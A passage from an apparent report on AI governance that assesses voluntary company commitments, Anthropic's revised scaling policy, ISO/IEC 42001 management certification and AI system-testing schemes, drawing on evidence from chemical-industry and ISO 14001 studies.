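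Eight of the 21 signatories to the full EU code were among the 16 original Seoul signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI. The other 13 are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI, which also signed in Seoul, has accepted only the safety chapter of the EU code. The other seven original Seoul signatories are not on the EU list: G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

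### Scoring companies against their promises

The White House had appointed nobody to check its commitments, so Wang and colleagues checked them. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met, and press reports and leaks did not count.

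Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree on about half, so the method worked fairly well, but about a quarter of the scores were open to argument.

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Protecting model weights | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
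| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 67% | 71% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 0% | 71% |
| IBM | 53% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 67% | 0% | 86% |
| Salesforce | 50% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
| Palantir | 47% | 0% | 100% | 43% |
| Cohere | 43% | 33% | 0% | 71% |
| Scale AI | 40% | 33% | 0% | 43% |
| Adobe | 37% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
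| Inflection | 37% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| Stability AI | 37% | 33% | 0% | 57% |
| Apple | 13% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

The companies' average score was 53%. They did best on marking AI-made content (92%), followed by public reporting (64%), research on societal risks (55%) and information sharing (53%). Red-teaming and work on society's greatest challenges both scored 35%, and rewards for outside reports of flaws scored 34%. Protecting model weights came last. The paper gives the average for this topic as 17% in one place and 23% in another, entirely because Palantir gets no points in the first calculation and full marks in the second.

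The score for marking content overstates what the companies did. Half of them earned the points because they made no models that produce sound or images, and so had nothing to mark. Without the four indicators for marking content, the overall average drops to 47%. Every company also met the indicator for reporting what a model can do, but a company that wants customers would do this anyway.

A company can score zero on a commitment it has kept if it has published no evidence of doing so. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Scores can also be too generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

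The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in the first round scored higher than those that signed in the second (69% against 45%). Neither gap shows that joining the forum or signing the commitments changed what a company did, because the leading developers may already have had practices that fitted the commitments, and the study has no scores from before 2023 or from companies that never signed.

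The study's method comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of large models each year on 100 indicators. These cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model's properties and its use in society. Researchers chose the criteria rather than taking them from a code of conduct, so a company with a low score discloses little but has not necessarily broken a commitment.

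### When a company changes its promise

Companies also write commitments for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of this kind. Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became capable of, for example, helping someone build a biological weapon. If the safeguards were not ready in time, it would pause development and deployment. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

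Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for easing its AI safety restrictions. First, the thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were out before the results came in. Second, governments had done less about AI safety than the company had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have defeated the purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing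 ahead".

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts review these reports only in certain circumstances.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund show that the first version allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency, but a later footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They write that Anthropic still gave the impression of a binding commitment and did not correct that impression.

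Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some of them conclude that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. Williams and Freund, who are milder critics, think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the policy change as an excuse. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But it kept its existing safeguards, and its new reports cover some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not have kept.

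That defence is reasonable on the question of honesty, but it does not help anyone who relied on the pause. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, promising not to develop or deploy models whose risks it could not sufficiently mitigate, and no one is responsible for deciding whether the new policy is consistent with that promise. Anthropic revised the policy three more times between April and May 2026, according to its version history, but it keeps the old versions online with marked-up copies of the changes, so outsiders can follow them.

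### Evidence from the chemical industry

AI codes are too recent for anyone to know their long-term effects, but the American chemical industry has a much longer record. Public trust in it collapsed in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created a code, Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices but no pollution targets. For example, a company had to have a programme for reducing waste but could decide how much to reduce. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. The association could expel members but had not expelled any for failing to meet the code.

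King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. Their data covered 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. American plants above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government, so the researchers did not have to rely on what the association said.

They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much each plant would normally emit, given its size and part of the industry, and subtracted this from its actual emissions. A positive result meant the plant was dirtier than its peers. They measured a company's improvement by how far its average result fell from one year to the next.

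Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that estimate relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They are therefore more confident that the code did not help than that it did harm.

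Companies that were dirtier than their peers were also more likely to be members, as one would expect if some joined to hide a poor record. An outsider who cannot tell members apart may give them all credit for the efforts of the best. The paper also considers a more innocent explanation, that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members cut theirs faster after 1990. The code may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it, a benefit that a comparison of members and non-members would miss.

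From 2005 the programme required members to be certified by an independent third party. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and on average found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

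These findings suggest that an outside check does little to make up for a weak code, though they don't rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare. The content of the code may explain this. An auditor can confirm that a company has a waste-reduction programme, but if the code sets no level of waste, the company can pass the audit without reducing much. Most of the White House commitments have the same weakness. For example, a company can show that it has done some red-teaming without meeting any standard for how much or how well.

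### The case for codes

The most obvious advantage of codes and commitments is speed. The first companies signed the White House commitments three years before the AI Office could enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Codes can also cover details that legislators would struggle to agree on and keep up to date. The AI Office plans to review the EU code at least every two years, and signatories can then decide whether to sign the new text.

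Codes can also work through peer pressure. King and Lenox describe how this might happen without formal penalties: executives feel embarrassed when others see their company lagging behind, staff absorb new norms, and companies copy methods that work. Anthropic similarly says that its policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. This is Anthropic's own account, though the other two companies' policies are public. According to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, companies that took part in the Hiroshima reporting also told the organisers that it had benefited them internally, but these companies were volunteers describing their own experience.

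The American nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent than the chemical industry. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the nuclear industry's own safety institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and regulation limited competition between them. A government regulator could step in when the institute reported a problem, and once ordered a plant to shut down. The leading AI developers are also few, and in Europe a regulator now backs their code. But they compete fiercely, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for no longer promising to pause on its own.

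Finally, outsiders can measure companies against their public promises. Wang and colleagues point to an index by Ranking Digital Rights, a group that has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. A later study, based on internal documents and interviews with companies and campaigners, found that the index had given campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use. Wang and colleagues were able to score companies on the White House commitments, but it was difficult because they had to decide for themselves what would count as protecting children. They want future codes to state what evidence would satisfy each promise and to require signatories to report publicly on what they have done, for example six months after signing.

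## Certifying how an organisation manages AI

An AI management system is the set of policies and procedures with which an organisation controls its AI. To have one certified, a company has to show its records to an outside auditor, whereas companies that sign a code of conduct mostly report on themselves. The main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that it was the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. A certificate is typically valid for three years, with shorter audits every year.

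Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and issue certificates, as the think tank CEPA explains. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these bodies. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply for certification, whatever its size. Brackenfold could apply as the maker of its CV-ranking tool, and the supermarket chain as a user.

### What the standard requires

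India adopted the standard without changes, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the same requirements. A company first decides the scope, the part of its work that the management system covers. Brackenfold could include the CV-ranking tool and leave out an experimental chatbot, as long as it considers its legal obligations and what customers and others require of it, and writes the scope down.

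Senior managers then issue an AI policy, which must commit the company to meeting the requirements that apply to it and to improving its management system. They also make someone responsible for ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard and for reporting to them on how well it works.

The company begins its risk assessment by setting its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely this is and how bad the consequences would be for the company, individuals and society, and compares the result with its criteria. The method must give consistent and comparable results when the assessment is repeated. Brackenfold might list the risk that its tool overlooks qualified women, rate it as high and decide to test every new version for it.

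A separate impact assessment covers how the system could affect people, when customers use it as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. With Brackenfold's tool, for example, a busy shop manager might reject everyone outside the top ten without reading their CVs. The company has to document the results of the impact assessment and consider them in its risk assessment, but it decides which outsiders may see them.

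The company next chooses controls, which are measures for dealing with the risks. The responsible managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. At planned intervals, internal auditors check whether the company follows the standard and its own rules. They can be employees if they are impartial. Senior managers then review the audit results, the monitoring data and any unsolved problems. When the company finds a failure to meet a requirement (a "nonconformity" in the standard), it has to correct the failure, look for the cause and check whether the same thing has happened elsewhere.

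### The 38 controls

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls in nine groups. Most require the company to define, document or assess something, but leave the content to the company.

| Subject | Number of controls | Example | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Review the AI policy regularly | How often |
| Roles and concerns | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns | How the process works |
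| Resources | 5 | Document the data that the system uses | How much detail to record |
| Effects on people and society | 4 | Assess the potential effects on individuals | Which effects are acceptable |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to test the system | Which tests to use, and what result is good enough |
| Data | 5 | Set requirements for data quality and meet them | What the requirements are |
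| Information for outsiders | 4 | Let people report harmful effects | Which channel they use |
| Use of AI | 3 | Use the system as intended | What the intended use is |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Make sure that suppliers fit the company's approach to responsible AI | What that approach is |

A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It draws up a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can leave out a control if, for example, it finds the control unnecessary when assessing its risks, and it can add controls of its own. The supermarket chain, which only buys AI, could reasonably exclude most of the controls on development, but Brackenfold would struggle to justify doing so.

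Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate while using quite different controls. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page for customers, states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A buyer learns more from the statement of applicability than from the certificate, but the company only has to make its list of controls available to outsiders "as appropriate".

### The first certification audit

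Sensiba's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a certifier's guide for applicants, describes a first audit with two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents to check whether the management system, as documented, matches the standard. The company then gets a report and some time to fix any problems they found. In stage 2, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe, including the controls from Annex A.

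In stage 1, the auditors would check whether Brackenfold has a policy, a risk assessment, an impact assessment and a statement of applicability, and whether these are consistent with each other. If the risk assessment rates bias as a high risk but the statement includes no control for it, the auditors can see the problem from the documents alone. In stage 2, they might pick several recent versions of the tool and ask for the test results and the manager's approval for each. They might also ask an engineer what happens when a version fails a test, and compare the answer with the written procedure.

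Auditors rarely have time to look at everything, so they take samples. Suppose Brackenfold released 40 versions last year and skipped the required bias test for four of them (these figures are invented). An auditor who picks five versions at random has a 57% chance of picking only tested versions and missing the problem. With 15 versions, the chance falls to 14%. A clean audit report is therefore better evidence that a company does not routinely break its rules than that it never does.

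ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, divides nonconformities into major and minor ones. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. If Brackenfold had never carried out an impact assessment, that would probably be a major nonconformity, while one missing signature would be minor. The company has to correct major nonconformities before it can get the certificate, but for minor ones it only needs a plan that the certification body accepts.

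Some companies get through all this quickly. E Com Security Solutions, a consultancy, advertises a service that runs from the first assessment to support during stage 2 and is "typically completed within 2 weeks". It says every client has been certified at the first attempt. In two weeks a company may be able to write its policies and hold one management review, but it cannot build up a long record of following its own rules. The advertisement doesn't show how common such quick certificates are, but the more common they are, the weaker a certificate is as a signal.

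### What the certificates cover

A certificate is usually a page or two long. The one published by Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, gives the dates of the on-site audit (2 April 2026) and of the decision a week later, and the latest date for the next audit. It also refers to a particular version of the statement of applicability, so a customer can ask for the right document. The scope is the use of AI to support software development and product improvement, in consulting and in internal processes. This wording does not make clear whether the scope includes AI features inside the company's products or only the AI tools that its staff use. The certificate states that it does not authorise the company to label its products.

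The scope on A-LIGN's (2025) certificate for Automation Anywhere, an American software company, is easier to interpret. It covers all the AI-based automation products the company delivers to customers, and mentions both the company's own models and those it gets through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A customer can therefore tell that the management system is meant to cover other companies' models too.

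Among the large AI companies, Microsoft publishes a short scope statement. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* names two services, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and explains that the audit concerned how the company manages risks in developing, deploying and operating them. It leaves out a good deal:

- Microsoft's other AI products. Microsoft announced certification for two of them, Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, separately.
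- The customer's own organisation and the way it sets up Copilot. A customer that wants a certificate has to hire its own assessor, though it can use Microsoft's certificate as part of the evidence.
- Any figure for how often Copilot's answers are right.

The other large companies' certificates differ in scope. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced its certificate in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that AWS passed that audit a year later without any findings. AWS's customer FAQ, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, says that the certificate covers its "AI management process" for the listed services and that customers do not become certified by using them. Google's certificate covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. Gauthier and Leist report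 in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's covers the management system for its Granite open-source language models. Anthropic lists its certificate in an article about commercial products such as Claude for Work, and refers users of its consumer products to a different page. It makes the certificate available through its online Trust Center.

It is unclear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. CEPA names the company among the holders, and StackPosture, a website that tracks vendors' credentials, listed one for it as verified in June 2026. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which the company updated in late July, lists certificates for information security and privacy and none for AI management. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have a certificate that it does not advertise,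 or CEPA and StackPosture may be wrong. A customer who needs to know can ask OpenAI for the certificate.

There is also no authoritative count of certificates. Vendors' figures for 2026 range from about 100 to under 500. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026 and says ISO keeps no consolidated global count. Customers can look up some certificates, including Google's, in IAF CertSearch, an international database.

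### Process and performance

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages risk, but no minimum level of accuracy, fairness or safety. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a certificate shows that a company has a documented, audited process for finding and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

In the invented test, Brackenfold's tool put forward qualified men and qualified women at rates 15 percentage points apart. If Brackenfold's own criteria allow a gap of up to 20 points, the auditors can confirm that the company ran the test, recorded the result and showed it to the responsible managers. The standard does not rule out a 15-point gap. If Brackenfold had instead set a limit of 5 points, released the tool anyway and done nothing about the gap, the auditors would have good reason to record a nonconformity.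 The company would therefore fare worse in the audit for setting a stricter limit, even though the tool is the same.

Brackenfold has to take the law into account when it sets its criteria, so auditors could object if it ignored the rules on discrimination in hiring. They can also question a risk assessment that doesn't explain why 20 points is acceptable. But under the standard's guidance on testing, the company decides which error rates are acceptable. If a system misses its targets, the guidance is that the company should reconsider or manage the deficiencies in several things, including the performance requirements, so it could respond by lowering the target.

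Companies sometimes claim more for their certificates than this allows. When the Gemini app got its certificate, Google (2024) told customers that the certificate "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". A process standard that lets the company choose its own controls can't support that judgement about the product's whole history. Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati (2026), in *AI Governance and Assurance*, a presentation for the British certifier BSI, quote a manager at a medical software company who thinks certification means that physicians can trust the system to give "reliable, accurate, and transparent" guidance. The presentation also describes a separate service in which BSI tests a customer's model for accuracy, robustness and bias. BSI calls this service complementary to ISO/IEC 42001, which suggests that the certificate alone doesn't show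 that a model is accurate.

EY CertifyPoint (2026), which certified Google's quality management under the older standard ISO 9001, states in a disclaimer that the certificate is not meant to give any assurance about the organisation's performance, because the assessment relied on samples. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a method for AI that controls physical machines such as robotaxis, addresses this limitation by adding a technical diagnosis to the audit. The diagnosis gives the reader a separate finding about the machine and does not change the auditor's finding about conformity.

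### Systems that change every week

Defenders of management certificates can reply that a test result soon goes out of date. If Brackenfold releases a new version every week, a laboratory's certificate for one version covers a product that customers stop using a few days later, and paying for 52 outside tests a year is hardly practical. A management system can require the company to run its own test before each release and hold back any version that fails. The auditors then check whether the company has done this.

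The standard allows for change, noting in its introduction that some AI systems keep learning and so behave differently over time. Companies must repeat their risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. Microsoft's Copilot has changed a lot since it was first certified in March 2025. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that it passed again the following year with no nonconformities, although Microsoft had added more models. In the auditor's judgement, then, the company's procedures kept up with the product, but the audit result does not show whether the new models make more mistakes than the old ones.

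This reply is a good argument for certifying management, but it depends on what the company counts as a significant change. Suppose the gap between qualified men and women grows by 0.3 percentage points with each weekly release. No single release looks significant, but after a year the gap is more than 15 points wider. Brackenfold would notice if it compared every version with a fixed limit as well as with the previous version. The standard does not prescribe either method, so a careful buyer would ask which one the company uses.

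### What is known about results

No study seems to have compared errors or harm from AI at certified and uncertified companies, or at the same company before and after certification. The closest evidence is second-hand. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites one study from logistics and one from clinical settings that found benefits after companies implemented ISO/IEC 42001, including greater resilience, a better reputation and more trust from customers. However, a certificate would probably improve a company's reputation whether or not its AI improved.

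*TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how a British logistics company applied ISO/IEC 42001 to an AI assistant for its staff. The company already had management systems for information security, quality and other subjects. It compared their requirements with those of the standard, reused what it could and chose metrics for monitoring the assistant. The paper is useful to anyone planning a similar project, and it suggests that the standard is much less work for a company with existing systems. However, it covers only one project and has no comparison to show what the standard changed.

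Evidence about results has to come from an older standard, ISO 14001, which has set requirements for environmental management systems since 1996. It works much like ISO/IEC 42001, in that the company writes a policy, sets its own objectives, audits itself and invites an outside auditor. It sets no limits on pollution. Researchers have had decades to study it, and in the United States they can again use official emissions data.

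In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that counted as major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. Facilities with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than those without one. This result is more surprising because the programme has only weak means of monitoring its members and punishing those who neglect their duties, the "weak swords" of the title. It is also more encouraging than the findings on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code.

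### Who chooses to get certified

The obvious objection to such comparisons is selection bias. Companies decide for themselves whether to seek a certificate, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that affect the outcome. A simple invented example shows how large the error can be. Of 100 factories, 50 have managers who care about pollution and cut emissions by 10% a year with or without a certificate. The other 50 cut them by 2%. Certification itself changes nothing, but it appeals more to the keen managers:

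| Invented figures | Keen factories | Other factories | Average yearly cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 40 | 10 | 8.4% |
| Not certified | 10 | 40 | 3.6% |

Certified factories seem to do more than twice as well, entirely because of who applied. If researchers could see which managers were keen, they would compare certified and uncertified factories with equally keen managers and find no difference. They usually can't, so they look for signs of keenness, such as a factory's earlier emissions and its record of obeying the law. They can also model the decision to apply and correct for it. Potoski and Prakash did both and still found a benefit. These corrections depend on the quality of the data and assumptions behind them, so the finding is reasonable evidence of an effect but not proof.

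A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies can also make a certificate look less useful than it is. This happens if companies with poor records seek the certificate to improve their image, as some may have done by joining Responsible Care.

In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that certified facilities varied in how well they had implemented ISO 14001, and that those with high-quality implementation had better environmental performance than those with low-quality implementation. Decoupling means getting the certificate without making the procedures part of everyday work. The finding fits Potoski and Prakash's result, since an average improvement can come from companies that took the standard seriously while others merely passed the audit. An outsider who sees only the certificate can't tell which kind of company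 holds it.

*Adoption and Outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 94 studies. Most reported benefits, but many relied on surveys of managers, who have reasons to speak well of a system they chose and paid for. Studies that use measured emissions, such as Potoski and Prakash's, are more convincing.

ISO 14001 gives some reason to expect that ISO/IEC 42001 will help companies that apply it seriously. The comparison is limited because a factory can measure the pollution from its chimney, while a company that ranks job applicants may never learn which good candidates it turned away. To repeat the pollution studies for AI, researchers will also need something like the American emissions data: figures on errors and harm that certified and uncertified companies must report in the same way. Otherwise, they will have to rely largely on what the companies choose to tell them.

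## Certifying an AI system by testing it

Unlike a management certificate, a system certificate can show the supermarket chain how often Brackenfold's CV-ranking tool makes mistakes, because it requires results from the tool itself. How useful it is depends on which cases the tests covered, what result counted as good enough and who decided both.

### From intended use to certificate

Schemes differ in their details, but Brackenfold would go through roughly these steps (the figures are invented):

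1. Define the intended use. The tool ranks applicants for shop-floor jobs in British supermarkets, using CVs written in English.
2. Derive the requirements. Brackenfold works out what could go wrong in that use, such as the tool overlooking qualified women.
3. Choose metrics and thresholds. The tool must put forward at least 75% of qualified applicants, and the figures for men and women may differ by no more than five percentage points.
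4. Test. Somebody runs the tool on applications that its developers have never used.
5. Review the documents. Auditors check where the data came from, how the developers built the tool and what happens when it fails.
6. Decide. The certification body compares the results with the requirements and issues or refuses a certificate for that version and that use.

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) explain in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that testing is essential because nobody can work out in advance how a deep-learning model with millions of parameters will behave. It may handle three or four inputs properly and fail on another that looks much like them. The only way to learn its failure rate is to draw random cases from the intended use and count the failures, which requires a precise definition of that use. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, a company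 that sells such assessments, but the reasoning is ordinary statistics.

### TRUSTED AI

TÜV AUSTRIA, which tests and certifies products of many kinds, began developing its TRUSTED AI scheme in 2019 with Johannes Kepler University Linz. A research centre in Hagenberg joined later, and in 2023 the partners founded a joint venture, TRUSTIFAI. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, presented the first catalogue, with about 200 requirements on secure software development, the AI model itself, and ethics and data protection. These are some of the requirements for the model:

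| Topic | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of method | Machine learning is necessary | Other methods cannot solve the task well enough |
| Test data | The developers set aside a test set | It is representative, they did not use it during development, and the result meets the minimum |
| Field test | The model works in safe, realistic conditions | Entirely new data, and results that satisfy domain experts and auditors |
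| Implementation | The algorithms are correct | A standard software framework, or reasons for not using one |

The requirements become stricter with the damage a system could do. At criticality level 1 it cannot harm anyone, and at level 2 any injury is limited and temporary. At level 3 someone could die or suffer for life, and at level 4 many people could. The 2021 catalogue covered only systems up to level 2. Brackenfold's tool is hard to place on this scale. Level 2 includes ethical violations "without identifiable harm to actual persons", but wrongly rejecting a woman harms an actual person, and the examples for level 3 involve death, lasting injury and major financial damage. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that their list of harms is incomplete.

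The developers first compare their own work with the requirements. Auditors then read the documents, interview staff and carry out a technical inspection of records such as test reports and measurements. An independent party must supervise the field test only at level 3 and above. A certificate at a lower level can therefore be based on tests that the developers ran themselves and the auditors checked by reading the records. Outsiders can ask for the requirements, but the notes on how auditors should judge them are confidential.

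*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the second edition, which has 13 sections on the model and more detailed rules for testing. Developers have to describe how the system will be used, what inputs it accepts and how an outsider could draw random test cases. To show why the sampling method matters, the paper gives the example of a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, 80% of which are blue and 20% red. If the test sample has the same mix, the system can score 80% by judging all the blue parts correctly and none of the red ones. If the sample has equal numbers of each colour, the same score means the system judges at least 60% of the red parts correctly. Either sample can be appropriate, but a buyer needs to know which one the developers used to interpret the score.

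The number of test cases also matters. Suppose a system has to be right at least 90% of the time, and it gets 94 out of 100 test cases right. It doesn't pass, because a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least as well in about 12% of such tests, and the usual limit is 5%. If it gets 188 out of 200 right, which is also 94%, that figure falls to about 3%, so the system passes.

### What the Austrian auditors found

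The 2025 paper also lists typical mistakes found in the audits. Some developers trained and tested a system only on data from German-speaking countries, although they meant to sell it across Europe. Others used image filters to imitate difficult operating conditions and never tested the system under real ones. Some had too few test cases to support any conclusion. Others ignored failures in unusual cases because the system's average score was good. In some projects, a few simple rules would have been enough, without machine learning.

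Several of the mistakes involve data leakage, where information about the test cases reaches the model during development. This happens, for example, when developers split images from the same video between the training data and the test data. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a well-known case from medicine, a model for detecting pneumonia. Its developers split 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at random, so images of the same patients ended up in both the training and test data. The model could recognise patients instead of the disease, and its performance fell when the developers corrected the split. Brackenfold could make the same mistake if people applied for several jobs and it treated each application as a separate case.

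These findings are a good reason to have outsiders examine how a developer tested, since a buyer who sees only the final score would miss all of them. But they don't show how hard the certificate is to get. The partners' press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), mentions numerous projects, but neither it nor the 2025 paper reports how many systems passed or failed. Without those figures, a buyer can't estimate how many unsound systems get certified.

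Schweighofer and colleagues also say that TRUSTED AI is not an accredited scheme, so "certification" here means a statement that the system meets the catalogue's requirements. According to TÜV AUSTRIA, the certificate covers only supervised learning, in which models are trained on examples with known correct answers. Brackenfold's tool would qualify if it learned from applications that recruiters had already judged, but a chatbot that holds open-ended conversations would not.

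### The Zurich scheme

Researchers at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences developed another scheme with CertX, a Swiss certification company. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, explains that they derived objectives from 38 documents, including laws, standards and guidelines. Each objective has "means of compliance", the things an applicant can do to meet it.

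| Subject | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |

To meet the objective of defining performance metrics, the applicant chooses metrics for each main task, states what performance it expects on the training, validation and test data, and justifies the choice. The objective itself does not set a minimum score. The applicant also makes the first assessment of its system's risk, which the certifier then verifies.

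For the technical part, the researchers identified more than 55 metrics and 95 methods, and tried out 35 of the metrics and 50 of the methods. They divide the inputs into regular cases with small disturbances, difficult cases with larger ones, and cases outside the system's intended domain. For example, a system that detects vehicles on a construction site should recognise them in a clear photograph, perform reasonably well on a photograph taken through a muddy lens, and signal that a photograph of a harbour is outside its domain. The researchers also built software that repeats the tests automatically whenever a developer changes the model or its data.

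The researchers tried the scheme on two image-recognition systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They conclude that the pilots demonstrate the scheme's effectiveness, but they give no scores or thresholds and do not report whether either system would have earned a certificate. The pilots show that the tools work on real systems, but not that the scheme can distinguish good systems from bad ones. The researchers could test this by giving assessors several systems with known defects and seeing how many they catch.

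The researchers found reliability and transparency easier to test automatically than human oversight. They planned to add fairness later, but noted that it has no universally accepted metrics. The supermarket chain therefore could not yet use the scheme to check whether Brackenfold's tool treats women fairly. The researchers also expected to need new requirements and methods for large language models, because these models' behaviour depends heavily on context and is sometimes unpredictable.

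### IEEE CertifAIEd and BSI

Forster and colleagues describe the aim of IEEE's CertifAIEd programme as assessing the transparency, accountability, bias and privacy of AI-related processes. As with ISO/IEC 42001, good processes don't guarantee a good product, so a buyer shown a CertifAIEd certificate should ask whether the assessor saw test results for the product and what limits those results had to meet.

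BSI, the British certifier, offers a testing service for large language models that companies have adapted for their own use. Brackenfold might use it for a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. BSI launched the service in October 2026, alongside others for biometrics and risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). It advertises the service with the slogan "Prove that the LLM you have adapted can be trusted." BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* promises independent testing against "clearly defined, measurable criteria", but gives neither the criteria nor a pass mark.

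BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an overview of its services, labels this service an assessment, not a certification. That isn't necessarily a disadvantage, because a customer would learn much more from a report with the questions, scores and failures than from a certificate, as long as the company that paid for the report agrees to share it.

### AIUC-1 for AI agents

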